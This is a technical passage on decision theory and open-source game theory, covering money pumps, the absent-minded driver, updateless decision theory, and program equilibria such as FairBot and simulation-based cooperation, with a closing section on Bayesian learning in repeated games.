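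Levy replies that a good reason to form an intention need not be a reason to act on it. The billionaire rewards the intention, and drinking adds only pain. Calling the intention a promise to yourself doesn't help, since you made it to get rich and you already have the money. Levy thinks Gauthier hasn't ruled out that it is rational tonight to make yourself act irrationally tomorrow. Someone writing an agent's code would write the same program on either Gauthier's view or this one, but the two views differ on whether the program acts rationally when it drinks.

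### Money pumps

Resolute choice also bears on an argument that rational agents must have coherent preferences. A money pump is a series of offers that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew all the offers in advance. According to the argument, preferences that expose an agent to a money pump are irrational.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) gives the example of someone who takes sugar in coffee. She can't taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, and in those cases she prefers less sugar. She can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three. If $A$, $B$ and $C$ are cups with one, two and three lumps, she prefers $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$ and $C$ to $A$.

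In the simplest money pump, an agent starts with $A$ and is offered $C$ for $A$, then $B$ for $C$, and finally $A$ for $B$ plus a small charge. If she looks ahead, she can see that she would accept the last trade, so she refuses the second and ends with $C$. Gustafsson blocks this escape by asking for the money first.

1. She holds $A$ and can pay a cent to keep it and end the dealing.
2. If she refuses, she can swap $A$ for $B$, which also ends the dealing.
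3. If she refuses that too, she can swap $A$ for $C$.

At step 3 she would take $C$, so at step 2 she is in effect choosing between $B$ and $C$, and would take $B$. At step 1 she is therefore choosing between $A$ minus a cent and $B$, so she pays the cent. She could have kept $A$ without paying by refusing every offer.

Gustafsson uses more elaborate money pumps to defend three of the four conditions behind the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem. For the fourth, continuity, he has only something close to a money pump, in which the agent pays a fixed sum for an arbitrarily small change in the probabilities.

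The same method may also work against the repair that Oesterheld and Conitzer described for causal decision theorists, in which the agent judges each option by the least favourable of several probability functions. Such an agent can be averse to ambiguity. For example, it might prefer a bet that a fair coin will land heads to a bet that extraterrestrial life exists, and also prefer a bet on tails to a bet that extraterrestrial life does not exist. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, argue that an agent with these preferences can be money-pumped.

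Suppose the agent is about to learn whether "the coin landed heads" and "there is extraterrestrial life" have the same truth value. If they do, betting on life is the same as betting on heads. If they don't, betting on life is the same as betting on tails. An agent that then likes tails at least as much as heads will have lost its preference for the heads bet, whichever answer it gets. An agent that then likes heads more will have lost its preference for betting on tails over betting against life. Either way, the agent knows it is about to lose a preference it has now, so an exploiter can charge it to prevent a later swap it knows it would accept.

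### Can resolute agents escape?

A resolute coffee drinker plans to refuse every offer, and so keeps $A$ without paying anything. Gustafsson objects that this stops looking reasonable once we spell out how it works. If she keeps $A$ at step 3 while preferring $C$, she acts against a preference that already takes account of everything she cares about. If adopting the plan changes her preferences, she avoids the loss by giving up her cyclic preferences, which is what the argument was meant to show she should do. If adopting the plan makes her unable to accept the offers, she has an option that the original problem didn't include. And if she values keeping to the plan for its own sake, she is giving weight to a past decision whose reasons no longer apply.

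These objections should worry a designer less than a philosopher. Gustafsson assumes that preferences are irrational if they cause trouble in any possible situation, however unlikely. A designer cares about losses in the situations the agent will meet, and an agent that reliably refuses the offers loses nothing, whether or not we call its behaviour rational. But the designer has to make the agent refuse reliably, and the agent's decision to refuse may not be enough to ensure that.

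### Incomplete preferences

The money-pump argument is weaker against an agent with incomplete preferences. Suppose an agent can't compare $A$ and $B$, even when either is made a few dollars worse. It might swap $A$ for $B$, and then $B$ for $A$ minus a dollar. Neither swap goes against its preferences, yet it has lost a dollar. But its preferences only permit this loss and don't force it, because the agent could just as well have kept $B$.

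Gustafsson therefore constructs a pump that forces the loss. The agent starts with $A$.

1. It can pay $1 to keep $A$ and stop.
2. If it refuses, it can pay $2 to keep $A$ and stop.
3. If it refuses again, it can swap $A$ for $B$ and stop.
4. If it refuses that, it can keep $A$ or take $B$ minus $1.

At step 4 the agent might choose either option. At step 3 it takes $B$, because continuing could leave it with $B$ minus $1 and could not lead to anything it prefers to $B$. At step 2 it compares $A$ minus $2 with $B$, and again might choose either. At step 1 it pays $1, although it could have kept $A$ for free, because otherwise it might end up paying $2.

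The reasoning depends on a precautionary rule that the agent should avoid a later choice that might make it worse off and offers nothing better. But the agent needs this precaution only if it can't trust itself at the later step. In 2023 Elliott Thornley proposed a simple policy for such agents, which is never to choose an option worse than one they have already turned down. An agent following this policy won't take $B$ minus $1 at step 4 if it has refused $B$, and won't pay $2 at step 2 if it has refused to pay $1. It can therefore safely refuse everything and keep $A$.

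Unlike the coffee drinker, this agent never acts against its preferences. Gustafsson discusses a similar policy, under which an agent follows its plan unless it prefers not to. He accepts that the policy would block his argument if rationality required it, but he doesn't think it is irrational to drop the plan at step 4, when the agent has no preference either way. He may be right, but then his argument shows that incomplete preferences are exploitable only in agents that ignore their past choices. A designer can prevent this by giving the agent a record of what it has refused.

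### The absent-minded driver

Forgetting can also undermine a plan. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a man in a bar who is planning his drive home. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and driving past both leads to a motel (payoff 1). The junctions look alike, and at each one he will not remember whether he has already passed the other.

If he must do the same thing at both junctions, he should plan to continue, for a payoff of 1. But when he reaches a junction, he thinks it is equally likely to be either one, so exiting seems to be worth 2 on average. He now wants to change his plan, even though he always knew he would reach a junction and his preferences are the same.

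Random choice improves the plan without removing the conflict. If he continues with probability $p$ at each junction, his expected payoff at the bar is

$$4p(1-p)+p^2=4p-3p^2,$$

which is highest at $p=2/3$, where it equals 4/3. A driver following this plan reaches the first junction on every trip and the second on two trips out of three. At a junction he should therefore have credence 3/5 that it is the first. If he now chooses a new $p$ for the rest of the trip, he expects

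$$\tfrac35(4p-3p^2)+\tfrac25(4-3p),$$

which is highest at $p=1/3$. The only plan that he would never want to revise in this way is to continue with probability 4/9. Its expected payoff at the bar is about 1.19, less than 4/3.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any paradox. They argue that a driver at one junction controls only what he does there and should take his behaviour at the other as given. Suppose he follows the plan at the other junction and continues there with probability 2/3. He is then at the first junction with probability 3/5, so he expects $3/5\cdot0+2/5\cdot4=1.6$ if he exits now. If he continues, he expects $3/5\cdot2+2/5\cdot1=1.6$, so he has no reason to depart from the plan.

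Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, reply that holding the action at the other junction fixed is one reasonable way to think, but not the only one. They ask why a driver should believe that changing his action now tells him nothing about what he will do in identical circumstances later. The question matters especially for a program, because the same code runs at both junctions with the same input. Holding the other junction's action fixed is then like a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma holding an exact copy's choice fixed.

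A comment on *The Absent-Minded Driver*, a 2009 forum post by Wei Dai, attributes the revised plan to double counting. A trip through both junctions involves two decisions but only one payoff, and the calculation at the junction counts that payoff twice. Counting each trip once gives $4p-3p^2$ again, which leads back to the original plan.

Sometimes counting by junction is right. In a companion note, *The Forgetful Passenger*, the same three economists imagine a passenger who is offered a $30 ticket at each junction. Each ticket pays $100 if the trip ends at the motel. If the car continues with probability 1/2 at each junction, the trip has a 1/4 chance of reaching the motel, so a single ticket bought at the start would lose $5 on average. But buying at every junction gains $5 on average, because trips that reach the motel pay twice. The passenger's beliefs at the junction are right for bets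 offered there, even though using them to revise the driver's plan makes the plan worse.

Aumann and colleagues' rule can't fully replace planning. As Wei Dai points out, several strategies may satisfy it when only one is the best plan. If the driver can't randomise, no strategy satisfies it, because a driver who expects to continue at the other junction should exit now, and one who expects to exit there should continue now. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board also constructs variants with a less orderly kind of ignorance in which the best plan doesn't satisfy the rule. Wei Dai asks why the driver shouldn't remember the best plan, or work it out again, and carry it out.

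### Updateless decision theory

That suggestion is a special case of updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed the same year. The agent chooses a policy $\pi$, a rule that says what to do after each possible observation, by calculating

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\sum_w P(w)\,u(w,\pi).$$

Here $w$ is a way the world might be, $P(w)$ is the agent's credence in $w$ before observing anything, and $u(w,\pi)$ measures how well things go in $w$ if the agent follows $\pi$. After observing $o$, the agent does whatever $\pi^*$ prescribes for $o$. It does what its earlier self would have committed to, so unlike a resolute agent, it need not have made a plan beforehand.

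Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the theory with a card game. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability $p$ that the card is high, and Alice loses $p^2$ dollars. Bob's own losses are set so that he does best by stating his true belief, and he is good at working out how Alice reasons.

Suppose Alice draws a low card. If she shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can tell that a hidden card is high, and she loses $1 whenever she draws a high one. Her average loss is then 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob says 1/2 and she loses 25 cents every time. An updateless Alice therefore keeps the low card hidden, although showing it would save her 25 cents this time.

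Demski and Garrabrant note that the game is equivalent to counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov posed in 2009. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on tails. You learn that the coin has landed tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth $4,950 on average, so an updateless agent pays. For an agent that updates on the result, paying only loses $100.

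Updateless decision theory goes further than Gauthier here. A hitchhiker who pays the driver is still better off than if he had never been disposed to pay. But once the coin has landed tails, an agent disposed to pay is $100 worse off than one that was not, so by Gauthier's test the agent may keep its money. The updateless agent pays anyway, for the sake of an outcome it knows did not happen. The theory also requires the earlier self to have foreseen every situation, which an agent smaller than its world can't do.

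### What rewriting adds to resolve

McClennen's resolute agent has decided to keep to its plan, but its later self is still free to do otherwise. An agent that can edit its own program can delete the instructions that would make it accept the offers at the later steps, or replace them with instructions that carry out the plan. The edit causes the later behaviour, and anyone with access to the code can check it. If Parfit's driver had that access, she would have grounds for trusting the machine that its stated intentions might not give her.

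Gustafsson's objection still applies in one respect, because editing is an extra option that may have a cost. If the coffee drinker can pay less than a cent to make herself refuse all offers, she should. If it costs more, she faces the original money pump again. Timing also matters, because once Alice sees a low card, she has a reason not to remove her ability to show cards. Removing it gains her nothing if Bob can't know about the change.

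Piccione and Rubinstein show how self-editing can go wrong. Suppose the absent-minded driver runs a program that tells him to continue with probability 2/3. At a junction he may follow it, or replace it with one that continues with some other probability $p$ from then on. If he assumes he would have kept the program at any earlier junction, his expected payoff seems to be 1.6 if he keeps it now and 1.8 if he switches to $p=1/3$. But this reasoning makes him switch at the first junction on every trip, which lowers his average payoff from 4/3 to 1, so self-editing helps an agent only if it judges the edit from the planning stage.

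### Choosing for a self with other values

An edit or experience may also change what an agent wants. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew considered how people should choose when what they care about may change, for example after starting a new career. He proposed that they maximise a weighted average of the utilities of their past, present and future selves. He allowed a range of weights, so that a self closely connected to the present one can count for more.

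Suppose you value a quiet job at 6 and police work at 4. The quiet job would not change your values, but doing police work would lead you to value it at 10. Give your present self weight $w$ and your future self weight $1-w$. The quiet job then scores 6 and police work scores $4w+10(1-w)=10-6w$, so you should join the police if $w$ is less than 2/3. Someone who considers only present values would choose the quiet job, however much they would come to value police work.

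The rule is Harsanyi's weighted sum again, with selves at different times in place of members of a society. It also leaves open how to set the weights and how to put the selves' utilities on a common scale. The weights matter more for an agent that can edit its values directly. If it gave all the weight to its future self, its best move might be to rewrite that self to be delighted with whatever happens. An agent that gave all the weight to its present self would treat every change in its values as a loss of control, even changes its later self would welcome.

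## What can players achieve if they can read each other's programs?

If Parfit's driver and the hitchhiker could read each other's programs, each could make its behaviour depend on the other's. Game theorists call this a program game. Each player submits a program instead of choosing an action, and each program receives the text of the others before it outputs an action in an ordinary game. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs.

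Most work on program games uses the prisoner's dilemma, played once. Suppose that cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, while defecting changes neither. A player's payoffs are then as follows.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | −1 |
| Defect | 3 | 0 |

Players who can't read anything save 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium.

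### Cooperating with exact copies

In the 1960s Anatol Rapoport argued that two rational players who know each other to be rational should cooperate, because they will reason alike and so make the same choice. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 achieved cooperation without that assumption by making the players programs that read each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls the solution McAfee and Howard found CliqueBot. It cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and defects otherwise.

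Two CliqueBots are in equilibrium for the following reasons.

1. If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2.
2. If one player submits any other text, the remaining CliqueBot notices the difference and defects.
3. Against a defector, the new program gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating.
4. Both are less than 2, so neither player gains by changing programs.

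Causal decision theory recommends confessing in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, but it can accept cooperation in a program game. There, a player's choice of program causally affects the other program's action, because the other program reads it. The players who submit the programs are still dualistic agents, however, since nobody reads or predicts their choice of what to submit. Program games therefore describe an engineer writing an agent, or an agent writing its successor, better than they describe an agent whose whole deliberation others can read or predict.

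### Which payoffs programs can sustain

Ariel Rubinstein's book *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (1998) and a 2004 paper by Moshe Tennenholtz, which gave program equilibrium its name, extended the idea to other games. Their results depend on each player's minimax payoff, which is the most it can earn when the others choose their strategies to keep its payoff as low as possible. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) restate Tennenholtz's theorem in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. If the players may submit only programs that halt, some program equilibrium yields a given set of payoffs exactly when the players could produce those payoffs by randomising independently and each player gets at least its minimax payoff.

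The proof generalises CliqueBot. Each program checks whether the others have the agreed texts. If they do, it plays its part in the agreed outcome. If one player has submitted a different program, it plays the strategy that holds that player to its minimax payoff.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, each player's minimax payoff is 0, so many unequal outcomes qualify. For example, programs can sustain an equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and gets 0.5 on average, while the other cooperates half the time and gets 2.5.

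In 2010, Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet proved a related theorem about commitments in two-player games. Each player chooses a commitment device that responds to the device the other player chose. Either player may instead decline to commit and play the original game. Under the theorem, a single set of devices has equilibria for every feasible pair of payoffs that gives both players at least their minimax payoffs.

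Players who can read each other's programs can achieve some payoffs that they can't reach by randomising independently. Suppose two friends want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other the cinema. If each tosses a private coin, they often end up in different places. Instead, each can choose at random between two devices. Both friends then go to the opera if their choices match and to the cinema if they don't. Neither friend can bias the result as long as the other chooses each device with equal probability.

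CliqueBot's weakness is that it compares texts. If someone adds a blank line to one copy, or translates it into another language, the two programs defect against each other. A programmer could give it a list of approved texts, but somebody would have to work out in advance which programs to include.

### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

Barasz and colleagues studied FairBot, a program that cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that the other program cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

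It is less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. The answer follows from Löb's theorem: if a system proves $\Box P \to P$, it also proves $P$. Let $A$ be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and $B$ the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. Each FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the other does, so arithmetic proves $\Box A \to B$ and $\Box B \to A$.
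2. If "$A$ and $B$" has a proof, then $A$ and $B$ each have one.
3. Combining these steps, arithmetic proves $\Box(A \text{ and } B) \to (A \text{ and } B)$.
4. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves "$A$ and $B$". Both FairBots find the proofs they are looking for, and both cooperate.

The argument works even if the two programs have different source code, programming languages or proof systems, as long as both proof systems can prove everything the argument uses. It does depend on each FairBot needing a proof before it will cooperate. By the same argument, two copies of a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other defects will both defect.

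FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, although defecting would earn it 3 instead of 2. Barasz and colleagues count this as a mistake. They compare CooperateBot to a cold virus that could make its host much sicker but doesn't, since people don't feel obliged to repay such a virus by infecting their friends.

Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program cooperates with it and that the other program defects against DefectBot, which always defects. CooperateBot fails the second test. FairBot passes it, but only if PrudentBot uses a stronger proof system for this test. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that no such proof exists would also prove that arithmetic is consistent, which can't be done within arithmetic itself. PrudentBot therefore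 adds the consistency of arithmetic as an axiom. It then cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, and defects against CooperateBot.

No program does best against every opponent, because anyone can write an opponent that cooperates with every program except that one.

### Proofs of limited length

FairBot as described might search forever. A practical version, FairBot($k$), stops after checking every proof of up to $k$ symbols. One might expect it to defect against its own copy, because it seems to need a record of the copy's search to predict what the copy will do, and a record of a search through all proofs of up to $k$ symbols would not fit in a proof of that length.

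Andrew Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem shows why this expectation is wrong. Let $\varphi[k]$ be a statement about the number $k$, such as "FairBot($k$) cooperates with its copy", and let $\Box_k$ mean "has a proof of at most $k$ symbols". Suppose the system proves, for all large $k$ at once, that

$$\Box_k\,\varphi[k] \to \varphi[k].$$

Then for every sufficiently large $k$, there is a proof of $\varphi[k]$ with at most $k$ symbols. FairBot($k$) meets the condition because it cooperates if its search succeeds. The proof uses only what the programs would do if a proof existed, without tracing the search itself. The proofs involved grow in length like a power of $\log k$, so the argument fits within $k$ symbols once $k$ is large enough.

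The theorem shows that a threshold for $k$ exists, but nobody knows how large it is. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux and colleagues proved a bound on the work needed to check a proof inside their system, which grows like the sixteenth power of the proof's length. This bound gives no practical figure for the threshold, because $(\log_2 k)^{16}$ is still larger than $k$ when $k$ is $2^{100}$. Levine lists the size of the threshold as an open problem and suggests tabulating it for small programs in a weak proof system.

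Searching for proofs up to even a modest length might take too much computation, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. Duclaux and colleagues found the outcomes of matches between programs that search this way by proving what the programs do, since running the searches would be impractical.

### Two programs that mirror each other

Duclaux and colleagues wrote their theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The code is about 159,000 lines long, and AI agents wrote most of it. Their work also settles a match that Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell had left open in 2022, between FairBot($k$) and CupodBot($k$), which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects.

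The solution uses a symmetry. The proof system has a symbol for each action, and swapping the two symbols leaves its axioms unchanged. Swapping them throughout a proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length. The swap also turns FairBot and CupodBot into each other. FairBot looks for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with it, while CupodBot looks for a proof that FairBot defects against it. The swap turns each of these statements into the other, so either both searches succeed or both fail.

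If both proof searches succeeded, CupodBot would defect even though FairBot had proved that CupodBot cooperates. So both searches fail, whatever the value of $k$. CupodBot then loses, because it cooperates by default while FairBot defects unless it finds a proof of cooperation.

Duclaux and colleagues also corrected a published example about a program that defects if it can prove the sentence "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch and his co-authors had expected the program to cooperate with CooperateBot. But if that sentence has a short enough proof, the program defects, which makes the sentence true because its condition is false. By the bounded Löb theorem, the sentence has such a proof when $k$ is large, so the program defects against everyone. The same kind of self-fulfilling proof makes the agent in the five-and-ten problem take the smaller bill.

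Twelve programs make 78 pairings, counting each program's match with its own copy. The Lean proofs decide 69 of them. The other nine remain open because one program can predict its opponent only by proving, within $k$ symbols, that some search of length $k$ fails. Whether such a proof fits depends on how many symbols a system needs to prove that none of its own proofs up to a given length leads to a contradiction, which is an unsolved question in logic.

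### Cooperating by simulation

A program could also find out what its opponent does by running it. If both programs do this, each starts a simulation of the other and neither ever finishes. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that avoids this. With a small probability $\varepsilon$, it cooperates without running its opponent. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program, with the text of Oesterheld's program as input, and copies the result.

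When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but every run has a chance $\varepsilon$ of ending the chain. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a chain takes 100 runs on average. The last run cooperates and every earlier one copies it, so both players always cooperate. An opponent that defects with probability $d$ gains $d$ on average, but it makes Oesterheld's program defect with probability $(1-\varepsilon)d$, which loses it $3(1-\varepsilon)d$ on average. Defecting therefore gives the opponent no net gain as long as $\varepsilon$ is at most 2/3.

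This design works even on a large neural network about which nobody can prove anything, and it treats any two programs the same if they behave the same. Unlike FairBot, it cooperates with a defector with probability $\varepsilon$.

With three players, the method can fail to halt because each run may start two more. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it halts with a probability of at most 1/9. Cooper and colleagues solved this by coordinating the simulations. Each program reads a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1 and counts how many come before the first one below $\varepsilon$. If the count is zero, it acts at once. Otherwise it runs all the programs, itself included, on the same sequence with some of the first numbers removed, so the simulated programs have lower counts and the nesting must end. A program with a count of 5 can respond to what every program did at counts 0 to 4, as if those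 were five earlier rounds of a repeated game.

Cooper and colleagues proved that if the programs share one random sequence, they can sustain any feasible payoffs that give every player more than its minimax payoff, including payoffs that players can reach only by coordinating their random choices. The expected running time stays finite if the programs store results instead of repeating simulations.

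With separate random sequences, simulation-based programs can't achieve every outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem allows. Suppose three pirates have 30 gold pieces, and each gets 10 if they all cooperate. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing, unless both of the others hire a lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9. Tennenholtz's theorem allows the equal split, because any two pirates can limit the third to 9. Simulation-based programs can't sustain it, because a pirate can choose to defect only when its count is high, and the others notice only when their own counts are even higher. They often don't both notice, and a single lawyer has no effect.

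This problem disappears in games where each player's action adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoff, whatever the others do. The prisoner's dilemma above is such a game.

### How much do the players need to see?

Barasz and colleagues concede that a perfectly reliable exchange of source code is artificial. An embedded agent may know only how another agent behaved in tests, or that the two have similar code. Duclaux and colleagues proved a limit on what such partial knowledge can achieve. If each player can always change what its program does without changing what the other program sees, the pure equilibria of the program game lead only to outcomes that were already Nash equilibria of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

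To study the cases in between, they used eight programs, including FairBot, CupodBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot. Each program receives a signal that gives the probability of facing each of the eight. It cooperates if the opponents it would cooperate with have a total probability of at least $\alpha$, which measures its caution. Transparency is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes on average, from 0 to 1. Behavioural signals make it hard to tell apart programs that act alike, and syntactic signals make it hard to tell apart programs with similar code.

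The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation is an equilibrium.

| Caution $\alpha$ | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural signals | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 1 |
| Syntactic signals | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 1 |

Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs that earn more than the average become more common. Every population at or above these thresholds ended in full cooperation, and none below them did. The sharp thresholds depend on the assumption that programs in the undecided matches can't find the relevant proofs. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still produces cooperation, but cooperative equilibria also appear and disappear at lower levels of transparency.

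Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, replaced programs with adjustable numbers, as in machine learning. Player $i$ sets a parameter $\theta_i$, and cooperates with probability

$$p_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i+\gamma\theta_j)}},$$

where $\theta_j$ is the other player's parameter and $\gamma$ measures how strongly each player's behaviour responds to it. Both players repeatedly adjust their own parameter in whichever direction raises their own payoff.

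Todorov and colleagues used payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating with a defector. When both parameters are zero, each player cooperates half the time. At that point, increasing a player's own probability of cooperating lowers its payoff at a rate of 3/2, while increasing the other player's probability raises it at a rate of 7/2. Raising $\theta_i$ changes the other player's probability $\gamma$ times as much as player $i$'s own, so it increases player $i$'s payoff when $\gamma$ is greater than 3/7. In simulations, the switch from defection to cooperation occurred at a value of $\gamma$ close to 3/7.

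Passing the threshold doesn't guarantee a stable outcome. If parameters must lie between −5 and 5, both players choosing 5 is an equilibrium at $\gamma=1.5$. It isn't one at $\gamma=0.7$, because either player could gain about 1 by lowering its own parameter. When Todorov and colleagues let neural networks learn how strongly to respond to each other, cooperation emerged reliably only if the response started out strong.

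An even simpler signal can be enough for cooperation. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022), each player sees one number that measures how different the two players' policies are. In one example, each player picks a threshold and cooperates if the number it sees is no higher than that threshold. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player.

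If both thresholds are 1, both players always cooperate. Suppose one player lowers its threshold by a small amount $d$. The gap grows to $d$, so this player now defects with probability $2d$ and the other with probability $d$. If cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3, the player who lowered its threshold gains $2d$ from its own defections and loses $3d$ from the other player's. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, although neither player has seen the other's program. In machine learning experiments, randomly initialized policies generally learned to defect, while policies first trained to cooperate with copies of themselves found partly cooperative equilibria.

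### Translucent players and perfect prediction

Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass proposed in 2013 that players can cooperate without reading each other's programs if they are "translucent", meaning they think the other player might notice their changes of plan. Suppose a player expects the other to cooperate, but thinks that if she switched to defecting, the other would notice with probability $q$ and defect too. In the prisoner's dilemma above, switching saves her 1 and loses her $3q$ on average, so she should cooperate if $q$ is at least 1/3.

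Halpern and Pass worked out which strategies are possible if all players are rational, believe that the others would stay rational even if they themselves switched strategies, believe that the others believe this, and so on. They repeatedly remove any strategy whose best possible payoff is lower than the worst possible payoff of some alternative. Cooperating can yield 2 and defecting can yield 0, so neither is removed. Translucency therefore makes cooperation reasonable for players with suitable beliefs, but doesn't imply that players will cooperate.

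In Ghislain Fourny's theory of perfect prediction, mutual cooperation is the only possible outcome. The theory assumes that players would foresee each other's choices correctly whatever they chose. Each player can secure 0 by defecting, so any outcome in which someone gets −1 is ruled out. That leaves mutual cooperation and mutual defection. With only these two left, a player who cooperates is sure of 2, so mutual defection is ruled out too.

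In games without ties, this procedure leaves at most one outcome, and in some games it leaves none. If an outcome remains, no alternative makes one player better off without making another worse off. The procedure assumes that predictions would be right whatever the players chose, which programs with limited time for proofs or simulations can't guarantee.

### Choosing among many equilibria

Transparency adds equilibria without removing the old ones. Two players who both submit DefectBot are still in equilibrium, because neither gains by changing alone. Duclaux and colleagues studied eight programs that were fully visible to each other, and found equilibria with full cooperation, equilibria with none, and one in which both players cooperate with probability 11/18. All 1,000 of their randomly chosen starting populations reached full cooperation, and FairBot survived in every one. This result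 depends somewhat on the choice of programs. When they added two programs that each cooperate with everyone except one named target, the share of populations that reached full cooperation fell to 97.5%.

Cooperative programs may fail to cooperate with each other if they are written differently. CliqueBot, for example, defects against a copy of itself that has an extra blank line. Oesterheld showed in 2022 that in the prisoner's dilemma, a proof-based FairBot and his own simulation-based program cooperate with each other, so players don't have to agree on a method beforehand.

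Agreeing on an outcome is harder. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues proved that with a suitable measure of difference, even very lopsided outcomes can be equilibria. But in symmetric games where each action adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff, and under some natural conditions on the measure, only one equilibrium leaves no way for one player to gain without the other losing, and it gives both players the same payoff.

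Many games have no such obvious answer. Barasz and colleagues point out that in a game with several good outcomes, programs modelled on FairBot turn the problem into one of bargaining, but this doesn't settle how to bargain. For example, three programs that must divide a prize by majority vote, and lose it if no majority forms, could read each other's code perfectly and still disagree.

Levine describes a more modest approach by Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, in which the agents' owners change the available actions and incentives so that no owner does worse, without having to predict how the agents will play. For example, the owners might have their agents settle disputes with a mock fight that the agents treat exactly like a real one. The owners would still not know who would win, but the fight would do no damage.

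## Can a learner predict other learners as complex as itself?

Players who can't read each other's programs can still learn about each other by playing the same game many times. A Bayesian player starts with a prior over the strategies its opponent might be using, where a strategy specifies what to do after every possible history of play. It updates on each move it sees and chooses a best reply to its beliefs. If the opponent does the same, each player is trying to predict a strategy that depends on the other's prior, and its own prior may leave that strategy out.

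The standard illustration is repeated matching pennies. In each round, each player turns a coin to heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 from its opponent if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. In the only Nash equilibrium, each player tosses a fair coin in every round. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, supposes that each player gives some weight to exactly three strategies for the other: always heads, always tails, and tossing a fair coin each time.

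If the matcher sees heads in the first round, the opponent is either always playing heads or tossing its coin, so the matcher does best to play heads from then on. Likewise, if it sees tails, it does best to play tails from then on. The opponent wants the coins to differ, so it does best to play the opposite of the matcher's first coin from then on. Neither reply is among the three strategies.

Suppose both players open with heads, and from then on the matcher always plays heads and the opponent always plays tails. After the second round, the matcher has seen the opponent play both heads and tails, which rules out both constant strategies, so it becomes certain that the opponent is tossing a fair coin. Every move does equally well against a fair coin, so the matcher never sees a reason to change, even though it loses every round from the second onwards.

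Adding the missing replies to the priors can leave other replies missing. As Meulemans and colleagues point out, once the opponent's prior includes the matcher's new strategy, the opponent's best reply may change to one that the matcher's prior omits. The players need a fixed point, which is a set of strategies that contains best replies to priors over the set itself.

### Merging of opinions

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied players whose priors do not rule out what the players actually do. Let $\mu$ be the probability distribution over infinite courses of play that the players' actual strategies produce. Let $\mu_i$ be the distribution that player $i$ expects, given its own strategy and its beliefs about the others. They assume that every event with positive probability under $\mu$ also has positive probability under each $\mu_i$. This holds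 if each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that player $i$ gives some weight $\alpha>0$ to the others' actual strategies, because $\mu_i(E)$ is then at least $\alpha\,\mu(E)$ for every event $E$.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins had proved in 1962 that this condition makes forecasts converge. If $h_t$ is the history up to round $t$, then with $\mu$-probability 1,

$$\sup_E\,\bigl|\mu_i(E\mid h_t)-\mu(E\mid h_t)\bigr|\;\to\;0.$$

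The difference shrinks for all events at once, including events about the infinite future. This result is called the merging of opinions, because two observers who agree about which events are possible will end up making the same forecasts. The theorem doesn't assume that the future resembles the past, so the players' behaviour may keep changing as they learn. The logarithmic guarantee for Bayesian learners also limits how much predictive score a player loses while learning. A player that gives the truth a weight of one in a million expects to lose at most about 20 bits in total, however long the game lasts.

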